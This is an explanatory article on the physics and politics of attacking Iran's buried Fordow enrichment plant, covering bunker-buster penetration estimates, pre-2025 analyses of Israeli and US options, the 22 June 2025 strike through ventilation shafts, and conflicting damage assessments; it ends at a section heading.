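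Damage distances grow roughly with the cube root of the explosive energy. The MOP's charge is about 130,000 times smaller than 300 kilotons, which reduces the 400 m damage distance to about 8 m, or 11 m after accounting for the MOP's fuller burial. This extrapolates the scaling rule very far, and even the original calculation was accurate only to within a factor of two. Still, if a MOP penetrates 8 to 12 m into medium-strength rock and can collapse a tunnel about 10 m below that, it would threaten rooms down to about 20 m. In weak rock, it might reach 30 m.

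A bomb can break centrifuges from further away than it can bring down a tunnel roof, because weaker shaking is enough to break them. The figures here are for tunnels, not the machines in them, so it is harder to say how much further.

Air in a tunnel carries blast much better than rock does. In *Osirak Redux?*, an assessment of whether Israel could destroy Iran's nuclear sites, Raas and Long (2006) calculated that a bomb with 306 kg of explosive produces a pressure of 10 pounds per square inch, enough to destroy most buildings, a little over 20 m away in open air. By the cube-root rule, that distance is about 40 m for a MOP. In the open, the blast at 40 m has spread over a sphere of about 20,000 square metres. In a tunnel 10 m wide and 10 m high, it can travel in only two directions, through a total of 200 square metres, a hundredth of that area. The walls, bends and side rooms absorb some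 of the energy, but the blast can stay destructive far beyond 40 m. A bomb that explodes inside a hall, or in a shaft leading to it, therefore does far more damage than one that explodes in rock at the same distance from the target.

### What Israel could drop

Israel's bombs are much smaller. Raas and Long list an Israeli-made penetrator of about 450 kg and two American warheads, the 900 kg BLU-109 and the BLU-113, which is used in the 2,300 kg GBU-28 bomb. King's College London adds the newer GBU-72, which the United States has reportedly supplied.

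| Bomb | Weight | Explosive | Published reach in concrete | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLU-109 | 900 kg | 240 kg | 1–2 m | F-15I, F-16I, F-35 |
| GBU-28 | 2,300 kg | 306 kg | 5–6 m | F-15I |
| GBU-72 | 2,300 kg | not given | 5–6 m | F-15I, reportedly |
| MOP | 13,600 kg | about 2,300 kg | 18 m, doubtful | B-2 |

Raas and Long say the GBU-28 can penetrate up to 30 m of earth, about half the MOP's figure. The two bombs therefore differ less in depth than in weight, as expected from Young's equation. The MOP carries more than seven times as much explosive.

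Israel has no heavy bomber to carry the MOP, so buying the bomb would not be enough. The B-2 is the only aircraft that can use it operationally, and it carries two. An Israeli F-15I can carry one 2,300 kg bomb and two 900 kg bombs.

These bombs were a serious threat to Natanz, where the halls may be only 8 m down. But if the cover was mostly concrete or hard rock, Dolzikova and Bronk thought Israel would probably need several hits in the same crater to reach the halls, while one MOP could reach them.

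### Reaching a room that is too deep

Several bombs dropped on the same spot can reach deeper than a single bomb, because each one starts from the bottom of the last crater. Dolzikova and Bronk expected that even the MOP would have to be used this way at Fordow.

Accuracy is the first difficulty. Raas and Long put a laser-guided bomb's chance of a direct hit at 60% and its chance of working at 90%, with half of the misses landing within 3 m. On those figures, two bombs in a row would land in the same 3 m crater about half the time, and six in a row about 14% of the time, although an attacker with spare bombs doesn't need every one to hit.

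In Tablet's *Can They?*, Austin Long considered a hypothetical plan for 25 Israeli F-15Is to drop 75 bombs on one point at Fordow. He worried that broken rock would fall back and clog the hole, but thought the plan could still work if the rubble added no more than 30% to the depth.

Going by Young's figures, rubble could be a bigger obstacle than that. He gives S for rock rubble as 2 to 4, so a bomb passes through it several times more easily than through solid rock, but still loses speed. Suppose each hole fills completely with rubble, with S at 3, and each MOP hits at 500 m/s. The first reaches 8 m, the second about 15 m, the third about 20 m and the sixth about 30 m. After that, extra bombs add almost no depth, because 31 m of rubble alone is enough to stop a MOP. Taking S as 2 or 4 moves this limit to 21 m or 42 m. The real limit would be deeper, since each explosion throws some debris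 out.

Stradling described an idea from his time in the field for getting around this, in which the second bomb arrives while debris from the first is still in the air, and a third follows it. He and his colleagues called these "sequential miracles", and he remembered people being both optimistic and sceptical. Each bomb has to arrive after the blast from the previous one has passed but before the rock falls back. Long allowed at least 30 seconds between Israeli bombs, partly because dust would block their laser guidance. The MOP steers by GPS, so dust is less of a problem for it.

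A defender can respond by digging deeper, which Jeanloz told NPR costs less than building a bomb that can reach the new depth. Many of the world's underground command posts and missile tunnels are 100 to 400 m deep, according to the National Research Council.

A bomb can also enter through an opening the builders have already made. Every occupied tunnel needs doors and air, and a bomb that falls down a ventilation shaft meets no rock until the shaft bends or ends. If it explodes there, the shaft carries the blast towards the rooms. American bombers seem to have aimed at Fordow's ventilation system for this reason in June 2025.

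Builders also know about this weakness. A right-angle bend is enough to stop a falling bomb, so Long assumed that no shaft at Fordow led straight into the centrifuge hall. A bend does not stop the blast completely, but long, narrow passages with several sets of thick doors weaken it considerably. The attacker also has to know the layout, including parts that satellites cannot see.

The last approach, functional defeat, stops the site from working without attacking the rooms themselves. An attacker can cut the electricity, block the air supply or collapse the entrance tunnels, and less powerful bombs than the MOP can do most of this. Centrifuges are vulnerable to this approach because a sudden power cut can destroy some of them.

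Cutting a buried site off from the surface is less reliable if the site is well built, since deeper sites typically have spare ventilation, power and communications. The effect is also temporary, because Dolzikova and Bronk expected Iran to start digging its way back in almost immediately after an attack on the tunnels. The attacker would have to keep returning to close them.

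## Before June 2025, who thought Fordow could be destroyed from the air?

Most analysts doubted that Israel could destroy Fordow with its own bombs. Many thought the United States could probably do it by dropping several MOPs on one spot, but some Pentagon officials believed that only a nuclear weapon was sure to work. There was wider agreement that bombing would only delay Iran's nuclear programme.

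### The 2007 study of an Israeli strike

Raas and Long studied a possible Israeli attack on Iran before Fordow became public. They circulated a draft in 2006 and published it in the journal International Security in 2007. They used Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, as their model. In that raid, eight aircraft dropped 16 unguided bombs, and at least half hit the reactor's dome. Raas and Long worked out which Iranian sites mattered most, how many modern bombs each would need, and how many aircraft would have to get through.

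They chose the enrichment plant at Natanz, the conversion plant at Isfahan, and Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could make plutonium. Isfahan and Arak were above ground, and about two dozen 900 kg bombs would be enough for both, with a couple left for the surface buildings at Natanz.

The underground halls at Natanz were much harder targets. Raas and Long proposed dropping 2,300 kg bombs in pairs, with the second falling into the first one's crater, and estimated that each pair had an even chance of getting a bomb inside. They thought three explosions in each of the two halls would probably ruin most of the centrifuges, so they assigned six pairs to each hall, or 24 bombs in all.

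Three explosions per hall is only an average. The chance that at least three of six pairs get through is 66% for one hall and 43% for both. Long later gave a similar figure for Natanz, about 45%, and more than 90% for the other two sites. If each F-15I could carry only one of the heavy bombs, 24 of Israel's 25 F-15Is had to reach Natanz.

Raas and Long still concluded that Israel could attack with at least as much confidence as in 1981. They thought the main difficulty in such attacks was now finding the sites. Fordow soon became a counterexample, because its location was public from September 2009 and the difficulty was reaching it underground.

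### Could Israeli bombs reach the halls?

Long wrote about Fordow in Tablet in November 2011. He thought a single large bomb exploding in the centrifuge hall would make all 3,000 machines unusable, so Israel only had to get one inside. His plan used 75 bombs, and he thought 36 hitting the same point would probably be enough. He put the chance of at least that many hitting it at between 35% and 90%, depending mostly on how accurate each bomb was.

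Those 36 bombs would have to dig through 117 m: 90 m of rock and the 27 m Long allowed for rubble. Two-thirds of the bombs in the plan were the smaller 900 kg type. If the ones that hit were mixed in the same proportion, their published penetration depths in concrete would add up to between 84 m and 120 m, not counting any rock the explosions cleared. So the plan works only if the total is near the top of that range, each bomb arrives at nearly the same angle as the last, and the hole stays open. Long said that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried this against such a deep target.

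The plan had other drawbacks. Dropping the bombs one after another would take about 40 minutes, which would give Iran's air defences time to interfere. The plan would also use every F-15I, leaving Natanz to aircraft with smaller bombs. Long called success "plausible" if his assumptions were right.

Others were more doubtful. In CSIS's 2009 *Study on a Possible Israeli Strike on Iran's Nuclear Development Facilities*, Abdullah Toukan and Anthony Cordesman concluded that an Israeli attack was possible but complex and risky, with no assurance of a high success rate. According to a summary in Daily Alert, they argued in a 2012 study that only the United States could deliver the necessary weight of bombs, check the damage and carry out repeated strikes.

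By 2025 Israel had better aircraft, but the problem at Fordow was much the same. Charles Wald, a retired US Air Force general, said in Reuters' *Military strikes are unlikely to permanently destroy Iran’s nuclear program* (2025) that Israel did not have enough 2,300 kg bombs for Fordow and Natanz. Dolzikova and Bronk said that short-range missiles might shoot down some of the bombs as they fell. Russia's Tor system, which Iran also has, had shot down guided weapons in Ukraine. Planners would therefore need spare bombs for every aim point.

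### What else Israel could do

Israeli officials thought they could do significant damage at Fordow without reaching the halls from above, according to Axios' *Trump presses aides on whether bunker-buster plan to bomb Iran will work* (2025). Heather Williams of CSIS compared the options in June 2025, after Israel began attacking Iran but before the United States joined.

Israel could bomb the tunnel entrances and the shallower parts of the ventilation system, but Williams thought this would leave much of the plant intact and perhaps able to restart. Israel could also cut the power. Natanz lost its electricity on 13 June, and Grossi said this would have made the centrifuges there spin out of control. Another option was a cyberattack. The Stuxnet malware had damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Williams expected Iran to have guarded against a repeat.

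Israel could also send soldiers. It had shown Obama administration officials a plan for commandos to land by helicopter, fight their way into the plant and blow it up. Israeli troops had carried out a similar, smaller raid in September 2024, destroying an underground missile factory in Syria. A US official told Axios that the Israelis had said they might "do it with humans" if their bombs could not reach deep enough.

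Williams thought sabotage had a high chance of success and the lowest risk of a wider war. She based this on Israel's record, but much of that record was cyberattacks and killings of individual scientists and officials, which are very different from storming a defended mountain. Donald Trump, the US president, dismissed the commando plan, according to The Irish Times' *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about ‘bunker buster’ bomb* (2025).

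Commandos would still have had a big advantage over bombers, because they could have put explosives beside the centrifuges and checked the damage. But they would have needed open tunnels to get in, so Israel could not easily have collapsed the entrances first and sent troops in afterwards.

### The Pentagon's doubts about its own bomb

In July 2009, two months before Fordow became public, the Pentagon asked Congress to let it move about $68 million into the MOP programme. It wanted the first four bombs ready for B-2s within a year and cited "an urgent operational need", according to Small Wars Journal's *It's a mess -- hurry and get a MOP* (2009).

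By January 2012 the Pentagon had spent about $330 million on its bunker-buster bomb, but its war planners had concluded that the bomb could not yet destroy Iran's best-protected sites. Entous and Barnes reported in *Pentagon Seeks Mightier Bomb vs. Iran* that the Pentagon was seeking another $82 million to make the bomb penetrate deeper. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, said the existing bomb could do "a lot of damage" to the underground sites but might not destroy them. He expected to have a version soon that would work against the deepest bunkers.

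Other officials disagreed about how much depth mattered. One suggested bombing the entrances and exits, because "you still need to get in and out". A former official said some planners thought only a nuclear weapon could destroy Fordow, since "you have to have something that takes the mountain off".

The same disagreement came up again in June 2025, after more than a decade of work on the bomb. Trump asked his military advisers whether the MOP would destroy Fordow, and Pentagon officials told him they were confident it would. Another senior official told Axios that the United States had the capability, but that the plan involved more than dropping one bomb.

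On 19 June, The Irish Times carried a much gloomier account from two defence officials who had heard a briefing based on assessments by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had tested the MOP. They said even several MOPs would not get deep enough, and would only collapse tunnels and bury the plant under rubble. The officials were unnamed and speaking second-hand, so it is hard to know how firm the agency's conclusion was or whether everyone there shared it.

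The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Bombs that don't reach the halls could still break the centrifuges by shaking them. An official who cared about stopping enrichment could therefore be confident, while one who wanted the halls themselves destroyed was not. The reports don't specify which of these the officials meant by "destroying" Fordow.

Outside experts also had different ideas of how the attack would work. Justin Bronk told Wise (2025), in *Can the U.S. Destroy Iran’s Deepest Nuclear Bunker?*, that if the Air Force dug down with one bomb after another, it would need spares, because the bombs had to work perfectly and explode at the right depth. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, was confident that the MOP was accurate enough. Tom Karako of CSIS put more weight on shock. He wanted the bomb to get far enough into the rock to "crack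 the mountain", so that the explosion would collapse the rooms below. Even that would probably have required several bombs on one spot at Fordow, because shock fades quickly in rock.

### Would a nuclear weapon have worked?

The officials who heard the June 2025 briefing said that completely destroying Fordow would take conventional bombs to soften the ground, then a nuclear bomb from a B-2. The Irish Times reported that Trump was not considering this. A White House official then told a Fox News reporter that the report was wrong and that no option was off the table, according to Common Dreams (2025).

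FPRI's *Why We Should Be Developing Nuclear Earth Penetrators* (2011) made a general case for such weapons, motivated by concern about Iran and North Korea. Cordesman and Toukan's 2012 study included a scenario in which low-yield nuclear penetrators hit Iran's underground sites, as Ploughshares' *The Impact of an Iran Strike* noted.

These discussions are often unclear about how large the weapon had to be. Williams pointed out that the smallest American nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, compared with about 2 tons for the MOP. But by the cube-root rule, five times the energy extends the damage distance by only about 70%, from roughly 10 m to 17 m, which would not have been nearly enough at Fordow.

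Scaling down the National Research Council's estimate for a 300-kiloton weapon suggests that a blast of about 2 to 4 kilotons, a few metres underground, would have an even chance of collapsing a tunnel 80 to 90 m away. This very rough figure is around a thousand times the energy of a MOP, so the planners who thought a nuclear weapon could do what the MOP could not were probably right about the physics.

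The drawback of using a nuclear weapon was fallout. According to NPR, the Bush administration studied a nuclear penetrator after the attacks of September 2001, but scientists found no way to get one deep enough to contain the blast and radioactive debris. Fordow is close to Qom, a holy city for Shia Muslims, so using such a weapon there would have endangered many people with no connection to the plant.

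### Destroying the plant or delaying the bomb

Most estimates of a strike's effect were expressed as years of delay. Panetta and his predecessor, Robert Gates, had both argued that a strike would delay Iran by a few years at best. In September 2012 the Iran Project, a group of former American officials and foreign-policy specialists, published *Weighing Benefits and Costs of Military Action Against Iran*. The report estimated that an Israeli attack could delay an Iranian bomb by up to two years, according to Ynet. An American attack with B-2s and MOPs could add up to four years if "carried out to near perfection", according to JTA. More than 30 former senior officials and officers endorsed the report.

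Some people were more pessimistic by 2025. Randy Manner, a retired general and former deputy director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told The Irish Times that Iran could quickly rebuild Fordow and that bombing it "might set the programme back six months to a year".

The main reason to expect only a delay was that Iran would still know how to enrich uranium. It could also have equipment elsewhere, since the IAEA did not know where Iran kept some of its centrifuge parts. Dolzikova and Bronk argued that Osirak was a poor comparison because Iraq's programme had been young, concentrated in few places and dependent on foreign help, while Iran had its own experts and many sites. They expected Iran to rebuild deeper underground. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Iran would almost certainly expel inspectors and "make a dash for the bomb".

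Iran's stock of enriched uranium made this argument much stronger. In 2006 Raas and Long calculated that Israel would need to destroy more than 98% of the centrifuges planned for Natanz, because Iran could still enrich with fewer than a thousand. With uranium already at 60%, it would need fewer still. A single IR-1 cascade could in theory enrich enough of it to 90% for one weapon in roughly four to seven months, depending on the estimate of the machines' output. A cascade of newer IR-6 machines would be several times faster. So even destroying Fordow completely would not have been enough if Iran kept the uranium and had one working cascade elsewhere.

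Both conditions seemed possible in June 2025. Iran said on 14 June that it was moving enriched uranium to protect it and would not tell the IAEA where, according to FDD's *Israel May Need U.S. Help to Take Out Key Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025). The Washington Institute (2025) warned that Iran might have more centrifuges at secret sites.

Supporters of a strike could accept all this and still think a delay worthwhile. Some argued in 2012 that it would allow time for other ways of stopping Iran. By 2025, Iran needed only days or weeks to make enough material for a bomb, compared with at least a year under the 2015 deal, so even a modest setback would have greatly increased the warning time. Gabriel Noronha, a former State Department adviser on Iran, said in the Washington Free Beacon's *What a US Strike on Iran's Fordow Enrichment Facility Would Mean* that Iran would need years to rebuild anything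 so well fortified, which is a reason to destroy the halls and not just stop the machines in them.

### What outsiders could judge at the time

The public could tell before the strike that one MOP was very unlikely to penetrate to the halls. Published depth estimates varied, and CSIS's *Three Things Will Determine Iran’s Nuclear Future* gave 80 to 110 m, but all the usual figures were far beyond what Young's equation, public since 1997, allows in rock. Grossi suggested that there might be rooms up to half a mile underground, which would be far beyond the reach of any number of MOPs, but he may have been describing the length of the route in.

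Outsiders had much less evidence about what a series of bombs would do. They did not know how well the MOP performed in hard rock, how fractured the mountain was, or how much rubble would fall back into each hole. Even a perfectly aimed second bomb might hit a blocked hole. The Pentagon had test results that could help answer some of these questions, but Axios reported that it had never used the bomb in combat.

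Some of the plant's layout was public. Satellite images showed the entrances, and Albright and colleagues had published drawings of the main gallery in 2019. But those drawings came from an early stage of the project, and attackers also needed to know where the ventilation shafts bent, how thick the blast doors were and where the backup power was. Inspectors had been inside many times, and American and Israeli intelligence agencies probably knew more than the public.

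Outsiders were much better placed to judge whether destroying Fordow would end Iran's programme. The IAEA published the size of the stockpile of 60% enriched uranium, and outsiders could easily calculate how little enrichment work remained. The length of any delay was harder to predict, because it depended on how many centrifuges Iran had hidden and whether its leaders would decide to build a bomb.

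## How was Fordow attacked on 22 June 2025?

American bombers dropped six MOPs at each of two ventilation shafts on the mountain above Fordow's halls. The shafts gave the bombs a way down through rock that was too thick for them to penetrate. By then Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days and had destroyed the power supply at Natanz.

Most of the public account comes from two Pentagon briefings, on 22 and 26 June, by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, and General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer. Only part of it can be checked against satellite images.

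### The blackout at Natanz

Israel began its attacks on 13 June. At Natanz it destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot enrichment plant and the site's electrical equipment. The equipment included a substation, the main power supply building, the emergency power supply and the back-up generators (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*).

The loss of back-up power mattered most for the underground centrifuges, which get their electricity through frequency converters that control how fast they spin. If only the outside supply fails, the emergency system can keep the converters running for quite a while. In The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021), written after an earlier blackout at Natanz, Albright explains that operators have to slow an IR-1 centrifuge in stages and let it settle at each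 one, which they can't do without any power.

As a rotor coasts down, it can shake itself apart at its resonant speeds. One way to damp the shaking is to build the rotor from shorter tubes joined by flexible bellows (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, told The Intercept that when a rotor breaks, fragments and metal dust can get into the pipes and break more machines. Iran might then have to replace the piping of whole cascades.

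The earlier blackout, in April 2021, also cut both main and emergency power. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic organisation, said it had damaged only IR-1 centrifuges and that enrichment at Natanz had not stopped. He had reason to play down the damage, but a blackout evidently does not always destroy every centrifuge.

Grossi was more confident about the 2025 blackout. On 16 June he said that it had "in great probability" severely damaged or destroyed the centrifuges, according to JNS (2025), which reported that 15,000 were running. He inferred this from the loss of power. The BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* reports that he had seen no sign at that point of a direct attack on the underground halls.

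Within days the IAEA looked at more satellite images and came to think that Israel had also hit the main hall at Natanz with penetrating weapons on 13 June. Albright and Faragasso, in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, found two or three small craters above the halls, which they thought were consistent with a narrow bomb whose charge directs its blast forward. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the damage at Natanz came from the blackout and how much from these bombs.

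Fordow seems to have escaped damage in the first week. On 13 June, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran had reported an attack there, but a week later he said his agency knew of no damage at the plant.

### How Iran prepared Fordow

On 19 June the satellite company Maxar photographed 16 cargo trucks on the road to Fordow's tunnels. By the next day most of them had moved about a kilometre away, while bulldozers and other trucks stood near the main entrance. Many people guessed that Iran was taking its uranium out.

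*Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (The War Zone, 2025) argues that Iran was more likely filling the tunnel entrances with earth. Most of the vehicles were dump trucks, and images taken after the strike show the entrances packed with dirt. Some of the dirt seems to have been blown outwards, which suggests that it was there before the bombs fell. Iran also filled tunnel entrances at Isfahan on about the same day.

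Iran most likely put earth in the tunnels to keep out Israeli commandos. Israel had been gaining control of the air deeper into Iran, which made a helicopter raid more practical. Albright and Faragasso add that the earth could help contain an explosion or hazardous material. Iran could still have moved something before filling the tunnels. Albright and Faragasso suggest that the trucks may have been bringing sensitive items in, because Iran thought Fordow was invulnerable.

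TWZ also raises the possibility that sealing the tunnels helped bring on the American strike by removing the main alternative, a ground raid. This is speculation, but the packed earth would have hindered soldiers without stopping a bomb dropped on the mountain.

Iran placed concrete caps on the ventilation shafts over several days to protect the plant from above, according to Janes. Caine would not give their dimensions but said the United States knew them. By Young's equation, ordinary concrete would have to be 6 to 9 m thick to stop a single MOP, and a second bomb could then hit what was left. A cap also blocks the shaft's airflow, so it could only be a temporary defence for a working plant.

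### The flight and the strike

The bombers took off from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri around midnight at the start of 21 June, according to the timetable Caine gave in *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), Iran Watch's transcript of the first briefing. Some of the bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy that only a handful of planners knew about. Seven B-2s, each with a crew of two, flew east for 18 hours, refuelling several times and using their radios as little as possible.

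At about 00:30 Iranian time on 22 June, an American submarine launched more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at surface buildings at Isfahan. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers to look for Iranian aircraft and missile batteries, and fired pre-emptively at possible air defences. At 02:10 the first B-2 dropped two MOPs on Fordow. The other bombers followed, and the attacks on all three sites were over by 02:35. The Tomahawks struck last so that explosions at Isfahan would not warn Iran that the bombers were coming. The Department of Defense's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025) gives a slightly later time for the MOP strikes, 02:15, and reports that the bombers' round trip took 36 hours and covered more than 13,000 miles (21,000 km).

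The operation involved more than 125 aircraft and about 75 guided weapons. Caine knew of no shots fired at the bombers on the way in or out, and said that Iran's fighters never took off. This was partly because Israel had been attacking Iran's air defences. Caine said the Americans had taken advantage of Israel's "preparatory work" along their route, but would not go into detail.

Twelve of the 14 MOPs fell on Fordow and two on Natanz. A B-2 carries two, so six bombers' loads fell on Fordow and one bomber's load on Natanz. Albright and Faragasso found at least one MOP hole above the buried hall at Natanz and thought both bombs might have gone through the same hole.

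Israel returned to Fordow on the night of 22 June and said it had struck the access routes to block them. Albright and Faragasso could not confirm this from the images they had. Blocked routes would have made the plant harder for Iran to reopen and for anyone else to inspect.

### Six bombs for each shaft

Caine explained the plan for Fordow at the second briefing, which Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025) transcribes. The first bomb at each shaft broke off the concrete cap. The next four were to enter the open shaft, travel down at more than 1,000 feet per second (305 m/s) and explode in the "mission space", his term for the rooms below. The sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. Caine said all six at each shaft went where the planners intended, so the crews evidently dropped the spare too.

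Each bomb had its own heading, impact angle and fuze setting. A longer fuze delay lets a bomb go deeper before it explodes. At 305 m/s a bomb would fall through 85 m of open shaft in less than a third of a second, so the delays had to be precise.

Six MOPs dropped one after another on solid rock would reach only about 30 m, by the rough calculation from Young's figures. If any bombs reached the halls, the shafts must have provided most of the depth.

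How far the bombs got also depended on how straight the shafts were, because a MOP that hit a bend at 305 m/s could dig less than 5 m further into medium-strength rock. Caine did not describe the shafts' route below the surface. Even if a bomb stopped at a bend, some of its blast could have travelled further. Caine said the plan depended mainly on blast and overpressure "ripping through the open tunnels" and destroying equipment.

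Albright and Faragasso laid the captured Iranian plans over satellite images to estimate where the blast would have gone. On their reading, one group of bombs hit a ventilation shaft connected to a central hallway that leads to both main halls. The other group, across the ridge, hit a service structure directly above the south end of the centrifuge hall. A blast that entered there would travel the length of the hall. Their reading is plausible, but the plans date from early in the project and Iran later made some changes.

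### What the satellite images confirm

The satellite images support Caine's account of where the bombs landed. OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025) describes two groups of three holes on the mountain, with ashy debris over much of the site. One group matches a ventilation shaft that was visible during construction. Albright and Faragasso call the other target an unknown service structure, while Caine called both ventilation shafts. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS thought the bombs had hit likely ventilation shafts and that the Americans had apparently left the entrance tunnels alone, according to Reader Supported News' *What Satellite Images Reveal About the US Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Sites*.

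It is less clear how twelve bombs made six holes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, said in the same article that the idea was to hit the same spot repeatedly and dig down. The simplest explanation is that two bombs went into each hole, which would also fit six aircraft carrying two bombs each. At the first briefing, Caine said the lead B-2 had dropped its two bombs on "the first of several aim points" at Fordow.

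Hegseth gave a different explanation at the second briefing. He said the three holes were vents that people had mistaken for strike points, and that after the first bomb removed the cap, the other five "went down the center hole". Caine had just shown a 2008 picture of a main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side. Albright still referred to six MOP impact points a week after the attack, in Firstpost (2025).

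The difference affects how much explosive could have reached the halls. If Hegseth was right, five bombs in each group entered the central shaft, whereas if the bombs were spread evenly over three holes, only two did, unless the side holes joined that shaft lower down. Photographs of the holes cannot show how many bombs went through each one.

Satellite images cannot show how deep the bombs went. The centrifuge hall is buried too deep to judge the damage from them, Decker Eveleth, a satellite imagery specialist at the research group CNA, said in Aaj News' *Satellite images indicate severe damage to Fordow*. Grossi told the Security Council on 22 June that the craters fitted the American account of penetrating bombs, but that nobody could yet assess the damage underground. He expected it to be very significant because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration, according to World Nuclear News'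 *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*.

Caine said that the crews had released the bombs correctly and that the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded. He knew this partly from intelligence he would not describe. Crews in the following aircraft saw the first explosions, and one pilot said they looked like daylight. A flash that bright suggests that some of the energy came out at the surface, as it would if the first bombs were breaking the caps, but it isn't evidence about the later bombs. Caine relied on modelling for what happened inside, and the video he showed came from tests. He said the military doesn't "grade our own homework", so he left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

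### Fifteen years of watching the mountain

The planners knew where to aim because the United States had watched Iran build the plant. In 2009 an officer from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) saw photographs and secret intelligence on a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. A colleague soon joined him, and the two studied Fordow for more than 15 years. Defense Daily's *DTRA Scrutinized Fordow for More Than 16 Years* dates the study to at least June 2008, but that seems to be the date of the picture Caine showed, which may predate the officers' work.

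DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025) reports that the agency's members studied the geology, the weather, the construction materials and the rock Iran discarded, which would have helped them judge how strong the mountain was. They also tracked the ventilation shaft, the exhaust shaft, the electrical and environmental control systems, and the equipment going in and out, which are roughly the things the plant needed to keep working.

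The agency then used tests to predict what the bombs would do. Caine described hundreds of test shots and many full-size bombs dropped on realistic targets. A DTRA official later told The War Zone that the agency had built a test site for the MOP and used the results to improve its computer models. The official would not say how closely the site resembled Fordow. In July 2025 the agency was still waiting for a full damage assessment to compare with its predictions.

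Much of the important evidence was visible only for a short time. *The Secret 15-Year Plan Behind US Strikes on Iran* (Morgan, 2025) describes a DTRA poster that shows both shafts under construction in 2008 and finished in 2009. The structure above the south end of the hall appeared briefly in late 2009 before Iran covered it with earth. Albright and Faragasso could still find it years later in old Google Earth images, so an attacker could have found this weak point without secret intelligence.

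### Why the shafts were there

Fordow needed the shafts to bring in fresh air and carry away exhaust, even though centrifuges use little power. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant or canteen. At that rate, Fordow's 5,000 square metres would use 0.8 megawatts.

The Americans aimed at openings that the plant needed in order to work, after spending years learning where they were, so the attack does not show that heavy bombs can penetrate 80 to 90 m of rock. Iran could cap these openings in an emergency, bend them or cover them with earth, but it could not run the plant for long without them. It also had to dig them while satellites were photographing the mountainside, and the satellites had photographed the southern structure before Iran covered it.

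## How badly was Fordow damaged?

The strike almost certainly stopped Fordow from working, but nobody has shown publicly whether its halls collapsed or how many of its centrifuges broke. Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from a few months to "many years".

How badly the strikes damaged the plant is a separate question from how long they delayed the programme, because Iran might still have enriched uranium and spare centrifuges elsewhere. Officials often treated an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

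*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects most of the early estimates of the delay. The table lists them alongside what each person or agency said about the damage in the weeks after the strike.

| Who | Date (2025) | Damage | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 21 June, US time | "obliterated" | none given | reports that the bombs had hit |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 23 June | significant, sites not destroyed | under six months | early military assessment, low confidence |
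| CIA | 25 June | several sites destroyed, not named | years to rebuild them | new intelligence from a "historically reliable" source |
| Director of National Intelligence | 25 June | all three sites destroyed | years to rebuild them | new intelligence |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Fordow "inoperable" | "many years" | not published |
| Iran's foreign minister | 26 June | "significant and serious" | none given | not published |
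| Albright and Faragasso | late June | Fordow likely severely damaged or destroyed | "a long time" | satellite images and old plans |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 23–29 June | Fordow's centrifuges not working | months to resume enriching | satellite images and the machines' fragility |
| Pentagon | 2 July | "obliterated" | one to two years | not published |

### The leaked intelligence report

Trump announced that the enrichment sites had been "completely and totally obliterated" about three hours after the attack ended. By then he could have known that the bombs had hit, but he could hardly have known what damage they had done underground. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, later argued that everyone knows what happens when fourteen bunker-busters land "perfectly on their targets". A scholar of intelligence replied in American University's *What Damage Did the US Do to Iran’s Nuclear Program?*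 (2025) that the mountain was a good reason to doubt her claim.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, issued a much more cautious classified report on 23 June, according to Fortune (2025). It drew on an early battle damage assessment by the US military command for the Middle East.

Seven people who knew the report's contents told CNN that the damage was mostly to structures above ground, including the power supply. One said the centrifuges were largely "intact", and another put the delay at "maybe a few months, tops". The New York Times reported a delay of less than six months and said the bombs had sealed the entrances to two of the sites without collapsing the underground buildings, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*.

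This is weak evidence about Fordow. The DIA wrote the report within about a day of the strike, without consulting the other intelligence agencies, and called it "a preliminary, low confidence assessment" (Defense One, 2025). Trump said the report allowed for either "limited" or "very severe" damage (*Effects of US Strikes on Iran Debated as Trump Claims Certain Obliteration* (2025)). If he was right, the news stories may have given only the least severe damage it allowed for.

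CIA director John Ratcliffe responded on 25 June, citing new intelligence that several key facilities "were destroyed and would have to be rebuilt over the course of years". Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said it would take Iran years to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

These statements conflict with the DIA's assessment of the damage, but not necessarily with its estimate of the delay. Rebuilding three large sites could well take years, but Just Security points out that Iran would not need all three to make a weapon.

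### The row over the leak

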